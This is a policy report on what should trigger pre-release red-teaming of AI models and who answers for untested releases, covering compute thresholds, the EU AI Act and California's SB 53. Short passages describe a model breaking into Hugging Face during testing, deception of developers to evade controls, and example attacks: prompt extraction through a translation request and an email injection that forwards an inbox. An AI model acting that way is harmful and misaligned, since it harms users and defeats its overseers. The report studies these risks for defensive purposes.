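# Triggers and accountability for red-teaming AI models before release

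## What red-teaming is and what has to start it

Red-teaming is structured testing in which testers act as adversaries to find harmful or unintended behaviour in a model or system. In most current work the model is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write replies, produce computer code or operate other software. Testers might try to make it reveal private data or take an action its user never wanted, so that the developer can fix the fault before release. By July 2024 every major developer claimed to do some red-teaming, according to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator. It is far less settled what obliges a developer, or anyone else, to start red-teaming, and who is accountable when a model is released untested.

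Definitions of red-teaming vary in ways that matter to anyone writing a rule. The US *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined it as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weak points, and said that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work. *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, points out that this wording also allows testing without an adversary. Ofcom also counts exercises in which testers ask innocent questions and watch for bad answers. Its example is Google's AI search summaries, which told users that eating rocks can be healthy. The adversary is still worth keeping in the definition, because without one almost any quality check would count as red-teaming.

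### Benchmarks, audits and penetration tests

A benchmark test gives every model the same fixed list of prompts and scores the answers, usually by machine, so the models' scores can be compared. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a current one: DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Scale tested about 30 frontier models (the most capable of their time), and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. But Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without being better at what the questions measure. Members of a red team choose each prompt based on the last answer, so they can find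 faults that nobody thought to put on a list, but two exercises rarely produce comparable numbers.

An audit compares a product or an organisation with a standard and ends in a verdict. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning from the security researchers Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. Presumably they would hold back for fear of an unfavourable verdict.

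In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a computer system. But a chatbot on secure servers can still do harm, for example by giving a teenager dangerous diet advice. Security red-teaming was already broader than penetration testing, since it starts from a particular opponent and what that opponent might try, such as sending phishing emails or visiting the building.

### One exercise from set-up to report

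A hypothetical museum has a chatbot on its website. The chatbot's hidden instructions contain a staff discount code, and the museum wants to know whether a visitor could get the chatbot to reveal it.

The museum can set up the test by following the steps in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. It decides what it wants to find out and picks three testers suited to that aim, one of whom speaks French. It chooses which version of the chatbot they will attack. It gives them the chat window that visitors use, a page of instructions, a form for their findings and one afternoon.

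The testers ask for the code outright and get a refusal. They pose as a new cashier, which works twice in many attempts. Then one of them asks the chatbot to translate its instructions into French, and the translation includes the code. They drop their plan and spend the rest of the afternoon on translations. For each success, they write down the prompt, the reply, the type of fault, and how serious they think it is and why.

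By evening the testers have sent 200 prompts, and 14 produced the code, an "attack success rate" of 7%. Of the 40 translation prompts, 12 worked (30%), while only 2 of the other 160 did. The testers' report names the version, gives both figures and recommends removing the code from the instructions altogether. The museum removes the code, runs the 14 prompts again, and keeps them as an automatic check on later versions. OpenAI similarly turned testers' prompts for its image generator DALL-E 3 into repeatable evaluations.

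The 7% depends on how many translation prompts the testers sent, and they sent many because those were the ones that worked. It is therefore not the chance that a visitor gets the code.

### From war games to government testing

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Kriegsspiel, adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams against classified computer systems. The 2023 executive order then brought the term into US policy on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but some government testing continued. CAISI later renegotiated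 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that dated from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Government involvement grew again in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. That alarmed officials enough for the White House to change course, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release, and that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. In June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) added a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access to models.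 By late October, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What a red team can and cannot show

If a red team gets the museum's code, it has proved that the code can get out, but failing to get it proves much less. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues warn against using red-teaming as a "seal of approval", because it assesses a system only on the tests people gave it.

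A test that finds no failures can be weak evidence that a model is safe. If testers send 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind that users send, and see no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million such prompts a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Red-teamers look for prompts that cause failures instead of drawing them at random. This finds faults faster, but the results can't support even this limit on the failure rate.

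What testers look for also limits what they find. In August 2023 more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and judges accepted about half of the submissions as real vulnerabilities. More than a thousand attempts succeeded in the most popular challenge, which was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. But the organisers had set all 21 challenges in advance, so the event could not uncover kinds of fault that nobody had foreseen, and some participants doubted that it was red-teaming at all. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers with little time kept returning to risks where harmful output was easy to produce, and may have left harder ones untested.

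Red-teaming suits faults that everyone can recognise, such as a leaked card number. Testers who set out to show that a model is "unfair" will end up arguing about what the word means, as Friedler and colleagues point out. Results also go out of date. OpenAI's own paper warns that developers often change a model after release, so an earlier finding may no longer describe what people are using.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way of questioning plans, and that AI companies have narrowed it to attacking things they have already built. They want red teams to work from the first idea, when someone can still ask whether the problem needs AI, until the system is retired, and to examine the people and software around the model as well as the model itself. On this view, a test that starts just before release starts late. That seems right, but questioning a plan has no obvious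 end point. A rule needs to require something more definite, such as an attack on a named version of a model, which can have a date and a written result.

### Why "red-team before release" settles little

Hardly anyone in the field objects in principle to red-teaming models before release. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at leading AI labs in which 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Agreeing is easy, though, because the term "red-teaming" leaves so much undefined.

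A requirement to red-team models before release doesn't specify how much testing is enough. According to Ofcom, a red-team exercise can be one person looking at a handful of harms or a large team covering many. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4, each for 10 to 40 hours, and Meta hired 350 people for Llama 2. A company that had one employee test its model for an afternoon would also meet the requirement. The meaning of "release" is also unclear, because a developer may use a model internally for months, then offer it to a few customers, then to everyone, and keep changing it every week. The requirement also doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for the testing.

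The 2023 order was detailed, but it required companies to report red-team results without expressly requiring them to test. Until NIST, the US standards institute, had written its guidance, companies building the largest models had to give the government the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, including biological weapons. Under that wording, a company that had done no such testing had no results to hand over.

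Even a thorough test may not lead to any changes. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it hard to add safeguards after red-teaming, and that some may skip this step because they are eager to launch.

### The six links of a working trigger

A trigger is an event or condition that, under a stated rule, requires a red-team test to begin. To work, it needs an event that activates the rule and a criterion that separates the cases that need a test from those that don't. It also needs an initiator, which is a particular person, organisation or program with the duty or power to start the test. There must be a definition of "tested", so that people can tell a completed test from a token one, and a record that ties the result to one version of the model. Someone must also be accountable for the outcome, even if no test took place.

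Suppose a company sells an assistant called Heron. The company red-teamed version 2.0 in March. Version 2.1, due out on Monday, can also read and send its user's email. The company's rule has all six links. An engineer's request to publish 2.1 is the event, and the criterion covers any version that gains a new tool. The head of security must then start a test. "Tested" means 40 hours of attacks on this exact version with the email tool switched on, plus a written report. The company's register lists 2.1 as untested, and the product director answers to the board for any version released untested. On the second day of the test, the red team finds that a stranger can send the user a message with hidden instructions that make Heron forward the whole inbox. The company holds the release and fixes the fault.

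Take away any one link and Heron 2.1 goes out on Monday with the fault in it.

| Missing link | What happens instead |
| --- | --- |
| Event | The rule requires a test "where appropriate". No step in the publishing process raises the matter, and the update goes out like a spelling correction. |
| Criterion | The request to publish comes in, but the rule is silent on which updates count. The product team regards email as a feature of the old model and carries on. |
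| Initiator | Everyone agrees that 2.1 needs a test. The security team waits for the product team to book one, and the product team thinks security already has. |
| Definition of "tested" | On Friday an engineer types twenty rude questions into the chat window, with the email tool off, and marks the version as tested. |
| Record | Nobody keeps results by version. The release manager remembers, correctly, that Heron had its red-team test in March. |
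| Someone who answers | The register shows 2.1 as untested and the head of security wants a week. The product director publishes anyway, at no cost to anyone in the company. |

The last row is the only one in which someone knowingly publishes an untested model. In the other five, people act in good faith and may never notice the missing test, so a penalty for defying the rule would not have helped.

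Published guidance covers how to plan a red-teaming exercise better than what should trigger one. Feffer and colleagues list planning questions, including which version is under test, what counts as success, who will see the report and who is in charge of repairs. These questions are a good guide to what "tested" might mean. But they apply only after somebody has decided to hold an exercise, so they don't cover what event should prompt it or who should initiate it. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that red-teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. In other words, a developer should not be the only one to decide how much risk is too much.

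## Deciding which models and changes need a test

Connecting Heron to email in version 2.1 didn't change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model produces. A rule that covered only "new models" would therefore have missed both the update and the inbox leak. Before choosing a criterion, whoever writes the rule has to decide exactly what must be tested and by what point.

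### What counts as a new version

Developers create a base model in one very large training run, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on regulating AI through the chips it runs on. Other changes to the model require no further training.

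| Change | What the developer does | What a test of the old version would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New base model | Trains a model from scratch | Everything, since there is no old version |
| Fine-tuned copy | Trains an existing model further | New skills, and refusals that the extra training wore away |
| Changed safeguard | Replaces, say, the filter that blocks questions about weapons | Questions that the new filter lets through |
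| Changed system prompt | Rewrites the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Secrets in the new instructions, or looser rules |
| New tool or internet access | Lets the model send email, run code or read web pages | Harmful actions, and attacks hidden in what the model reads |

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything that the same company does to a model, from the start of its large training run onwards, as part of one model's life, so fine-tuning or compressing the model does not create a new one. This avoids arguments about when a model becomes new, but it also removes an obvious trigger for a test. Suppliers of the most powerful models must instead assess risks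 continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Companies might disagree about whether adding an email tool is a key decision.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer of frontier models to publish a report each time it deploys a new one or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers set their own criteria and have to explain them in their published safety frameworks. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have let the Commerce Department write the criteria, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

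An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to listing every kind of change. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the bill also covered "derivatives" of a large model, including exact copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. An unchanged model connected to an email tool would fit the last category.

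The safest approach is to test the exact combination of weights, safeguards, tools and settings that users will get. This requires many tests, and a company that edits its system prompt every week can't hold a 40-hour exercise each time. But the size of the test can depend on the change. After a small edit to the system prompt, it may be enough to re-run attacks that worked in the past, as the museum did with its 14 prompts. A new tool allows attacks that nobody has tried yet, so testing it requires people to think them up.

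### The moment a test has to come before

Models are usually released in stages, so a test required only before the public stage can come months after people have started relying on the model. Some developers add a further stage in which they publish the weights.

Internal deployment can last a long time. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that Anthropic made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before deploying it. Some companies keep a model for internal use permanently. Pistillo worries most about the use of internal models to design and train later ones. A model that does this work needs access to the company's code and computers, so a fault in it could weaken the company's security or carry over into the next model.

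Pistillo explains that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to suppliers that put AI systems "into service", which could include putting them into service for their own use. But it exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines partly resolve the question by counting a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that lets an unreleased model decide customers' complaints would probably be covered, but one that uses the model only to write research code might not be.

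SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from internal use of their own frontier models and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Their safety frameworks must also describe how they review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

Testing a model requires running it, so a rule that requires tests "before internal deployment" has to define deployment more narrowly than any use inside the company. Internal use can also begin before training ends, as it did when Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. A workable rule could let the test team and the engineers training a model run it freely, but require a red-team test before other staff can use it or before it gets access to company code, passwords or training systems. The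 rule would cover access because faults in a model matter more once it can act on something valuable.

Limited partner access is harder to classify because outside testers are partners too. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Without that exception, a developer would have to publish its report before outside testers could start work. But the exception also gives developers a reason to describe early customers as evaluators. A company that pays for access and runs its business on the model is not mainly evaluating it, even if the contract describes the company as an evaluator. In the EU, supplying a single customer can be enough to place a model on the market, because the guidelines count it as on the market once a supplier has copied it onto a customer's own computers.

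When a developer releases a model to the public through a website or an app, it still runs the model on its own servers, so it can add a filter overnight or switch the model off. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, pass them on and run the model on a private computer with no connection to the developer. Taking down the original download page does not affect those copies. The Commission can order a supplier to recall a model from the market, but the supplier has no practical way to recall copies that other people have downloaded.

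Published weights also let people undo the developer's safety work. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. Controls on a hosting platform can survive, but they don't help if someone runs the model on their own computer. A red team that uses only the chat window is therefore testing weaker attacks than the model will face. Some testers should have the weights and permission to fine-tune them before publication, because a fault found afterward will stay in every copy people have already made.

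### Training compute as a criterion

Lawmakers' most common criterion has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This criterion is based on scaling laws, which describe how models improve fairly predictably with more computation, data and parameters.

Developers can estimate training compute without any special access. For many large language models, the Commission's guidelines give the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute, P is the number of parameters (roughly, weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. Developers can also multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By the guidelines' figures for the H100, a widely used chip, 50,000 H100s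 would perform 10^25 operations in about 5 days and 10^26 in about 47 days.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The model's supplier then has extra duties, including adversarial testing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve their chips in advance, the notice can be due before training is complete. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while suppliers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

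The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in either direction. A supplier can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting test scores, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. Having safeguards doesn't exempt a model, because in the Commission's view a risk that needs safeguards is still a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent suppliers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

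California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same figure but, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have stopped the original training run just below the threshold and called any further training fine-tuning.

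Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which computation counts. In the EU, a supplier has to count the computation it used to generate private training data, including any examples it threw away. It doesn't have to count computation used for red-teaming, failed experiments or training a separate model from which the new one learned. The EU allows estimates to be off by up to 30%. California's SB 53 lists fewer items and sets no margin of error, so two careful engineers could disagree about whether the same model crosses its threshold.

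### How a capable model stays under the line

The exclusion of separate models matters because of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the supplier may have to count the computation used to generate the teacher's answers, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing an existing model can reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about tenfold. If the law adjusted for this saving, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could count as 2 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold.

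Small developers have good reasons to use distillation whatever the law says. *Scale or Reason* (2025) studied models of up to 14 billion parameters and compared training on a teacher's worked reasoning with ordinary fine-tuning at equal cost. It notes that at these sizes reinforcement learning usually produces weaker models than distillation and costs substantially more. Distillation is therefore the cheapest way to build a small model that reasons well, and its largest expense, training the teacher, is left out of the compute count.

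A second way around the threshold is to use more computation when the model runs. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation at run time can usually replace about 100 times more in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, might then match one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation at run time can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more in training.

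Answers at that price are too expensive for ordinary chat, but they could be worth it to a criminal who needs one working attack on a bank. Ansari found no mention of run-time computing in the EU Act, the revoked US order or the British approach. It would also be hard to include in a count made before release, because customers use much of it afterwards.

Fine-tuning that uses little compute weakens the threshold less than distillation does for general ability, but more for particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain in general performance, about 2%, only once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They proposed that US law start counting fine-tuning compute when it reaches 15% of the original. But they also describe three families of fine-tuned models, including one trained further on mathematics, that used less than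 10% of the original compute and scored higher than the models they were built from. A model could presumably gain a dangerous skill in the same way.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate takes 20% to 76% less compute than starting from scratch. They suggest adjusting the legal compute count for all of these methods, but warn that their estimates come from experiments with other aims. An adjusted count would be closer to the model's real ability than a plain total, but much easier to dispute. A regulator would have to argue about how much compute a particular distillation had saved before anyone started a test.

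### Why keep a compute threshold at all

The best argument for using compute as a trigger is that it can be estimated early and with little effort. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and its chip purchases and electricity bills give outsiders evidence to check.

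*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It argues that regulators should use compute to pick out models for closer attention, not to make high-stakes decisions. Ansari also keeps compute as a first filter, despite all the ways to get around it. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the 10^25 line as the most concrete of several ways for the EU to identify models with systemic risk.

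As a first filter, the European threshold of 10^25 operations may now pick out too many models and waste effort. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and no known model was above 10^26. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but it would also let more distilled models through without a test.

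This defence holds for new base models, because an expensive training run is a good reason to expect new abilities, and an unnecessary red-team test costs little compared with the run. It fails for changes after release. A compute threshold set at any level would miss Heron 2.1, because connecting a model to email takes no training.

### Developer size and capability scores

SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and developer size. Any company over the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", but the heavier duties apply to a "large" one, whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a big corporation from avoiding those duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

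Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A new company could raise several billion dollars, train a frontier model and sell nothing for a year, and it would not count as a large developer under SB 53. The Great American AI Act draft went further and excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, drops that minimum. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may require another law.

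*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The choice matters beyond the state because New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. Company size is a sensible basis for deciding how much paperwork a company can handle, but a less sensible one for deciding whether a model needs a test, because the danger to a user is the same whoever built it.

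Capability scores measure danger more directly than training compute does. A developer might give a model tasks in biology or hacking, and order a full red-team test if its score passes a set level. This rule could catch a distilled model that falls below a compute threshold. It could also work after an update if someone reruns the tasks.

The AI Act's standard is based on capability. A model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and training compute only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission expects the level to rise as models improve. But a model that could help someone build a weapon last year still can, even if a rival has overtaken it. A fixed level for each danger would avoid this problem, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they define such levels for catastrophic risks.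 Pistillo quotes one from Anthropic, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher".

A developer must test a model to learn whether it needs a long red-team test by humans, but this first test can be short and automatic. Overfitting can make the short test's score too high, which leads to an unnecessary red-team test. A score that is too low is worse, because the model could then skip a red-team test it needs. A developer could get a low score by running the model without tools, or by allowing it only a few seconds of reasoning when customers can buy an hour. The rule should therefore require testers to give the model at least the tools and run time that its users will have.

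### The size of a change and the time since the last test

The Commission treats a company that modifies another's general-purpose model as the supplier of a new model if the changes take more than a third as much compute as the original training did. The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the same duties, including adversarial testing.

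The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". Under SB 1047's fixed threshold, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. Both thresholds are far above the level at which Pistillo and Villalobos saw fine-tuned models improve. Both also measure a change by the computation used to make it, and a new system prompt requires none.

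A list of changes would work better for updates. It could require a test whenever a version gains a tool, connects to the internet, loses a safeguard or goes to a new group of users such as children. Product teams can check such a list quickly, but they can also get around it by splitting a big change into many that are each too small to be on the list. To prevent that, the rule can require teams to compare each version with the last one that had a full test, instead of the version just before it.

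Testing at set intervals requires no judgment about which changes matter. It also catches products that have stayed the same while attackers have invented new methods. Some developers set their own test intervals. SB 53 sets several deadlines, but they are for paperwork. For example, large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but the review doesn't require anyone to attack a model.

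A time limit alone would not have triggered a new test for Heron, because its March test was still recent when version 2.1 was due out. It also encourages a company to hold its yearly test the week before a major upgrade, so that the red team tests the simpler product. A time limit is useful for catching what the other criteria miss, as long as testing an old version doesn't restart the time limit for a new one.

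### Intended use and incidents

A small model can do serious harm even if it is far below any compute threshold. For example, a model that ranks job applicants may unfairly reject thousands of people. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed these rules. They will apply to most such uses from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

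Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the supplier gives it in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if the supplier presents it as broadly useful and does not exclude high-risk uses. In hiring, for example, a tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording is outside the high-risk rules, but one that filters candidates is covered if its scores are the main basis for the decision.

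A supplier can avoid the high-risk label by writing "not for use in hiring" in its terms and doing little to find out whether customers comply. The Act sometimes moves duties to a customer or distributor, but the customer may know far less about the model's faults than the supplier does. Intended use is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore the supplier's terms.

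Incidents show where the other criteria and earlier tests failed. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, when either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

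In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but these incidents don't trigger a new red-team test. The Great American AI Act draft would have let the head of CAISI order an extra audit after an incident or a substantial modification. California's definitions are too narrow for deciding when to start a test. They exclude Heron's leaking inbox and the theft of a model's weights when nobody is hurt, even though a developer should want to know at once what a thief can do with stolen weights.

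If the bar is low enough that every recorded near miss starts an expensive test, staff have a reason to record fewer of them. Developers can reduce that temptation by asking an engineer to reproduce the failure first, and bringing in a red team to look for related ones only if the engineer succeeds. Incidents can still only supplement the other criteria, because they trigger a test only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed.

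### One model under two laws

Suppose a company called Alder trains a general-purpose base model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and further tuning takes another 1 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, 5% over the California threshold, but the tuning is only about 10.5% of the original compute, far below one third. The result depends on who does the tuning.

If Alder tunes the model itself, its EU obligations change little. The base model was already 9.5 times over the EU threshold, so Alder had to notify the Commission and carry out adversarial testing whether or not it tuned the model. The tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle, so it creates no new model or supplier, but Alder has to keep assessing the risks, including any that the tuning adds. The one-third rule doesn't apply because it covers only companies that modify someone else's model.

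Under California's SB 53, the tuning turns Alder's model into a frontier model, so Alder has to publish a report on it by the day it deploys it. If Alder planned the tuning from the start, it was a frontier developer from the time training began, because the law counts the computing power that a developer "intends to use". If Alder is also a large developer, the report has to include its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. SB 53 does not itself require a red-team test, but it requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a duty to red-team the model would come from that framework.

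Now suppose Alder sells the base model to another company, Birch, which does the tuning on its own computers. In the EU, the threshold for becoming the supplier of a new model is a third of the original compute, or about 3.2 × 10^25 operations here, and Birch has used less than a third of that. Alder keeps its duties for the original, but nobody has a duty under these rules to red-team Birch's version as a new model. The Commission reasons that the original supplier can't foresee how risks will change after a modification above the threshold, which implies that the supplier can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That assumption is optimistic, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

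The answer changes if Birch can neither find out nor estimate how much compute Alder used. The Commission then uses the 10^25 threshold in place of the unknown figure, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Birch's tuning used three times that amount, so Birch becomes the supplier of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission and test the model. Alder could prevent this by disclosing how much compute it used. If Birch had instead tuned the model through Alder's servers, the Commission might treat Alder as having made the change, since control of the weights is an important factor.

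California's text is harder to apply to Birch. The tuned model seems to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the 10^26 threshold, and Birch has used only a tenth of that amount. Alder used more than Birch, but its own model also stayed below the threshold. On a literal reading, the tuned model is a frontier model without a frontier developer, so neither company has to report on it. The Department of Technology has to review both definitions by 1 January 2027.

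## When the developer starts the test

In the example of Alder and Birch, every duty fell on a company that had trained or tuned the model. Most testing likewise rests with the developer, who decides when a test is due, runs it, and chooses how to respond to the results. Laws set some of the triggers, but much of the detail comes from developers' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on what they test for, when they test, and how they use the results.

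### What the developer can do first

A developer knows about a new model long before anyone else and can test it during training. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still developing a model called Astra, a few days of internal evaluations showed large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI then expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

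By 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An outside tester could not have begun this work in early August unless OpenAI had first revealed that the model existed.

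The developer can also see inside the model and stop the training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is monitoring rather than red-teaming, because nobody is attacking the model, but the findings can help a red team decide what to test.

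Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that the company gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks, and they saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. Outsiders who received the model only at release would have found these failures later, when many more people were exposed to them.

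But a developer can be first to know about a model and still misjudge it. During a test earlier in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so its misjudgment also left the model without the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

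### The conflict of interest

Any delay costs the developer money. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face breach and the Astra results, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. But if a released model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. The developer bears some of that harm through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but a company that considered only its own losses would still test less than the public would want.

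A developer also judges its own work, which matters because the evidence is often unclear. When it announced a new version of its safety framework in February, Anthropic (2026) described this problem in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that they are safe. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company says it added safeguards despite the uncertainty. Another company could decide that the same results proved nothing and release its model without safeguards.

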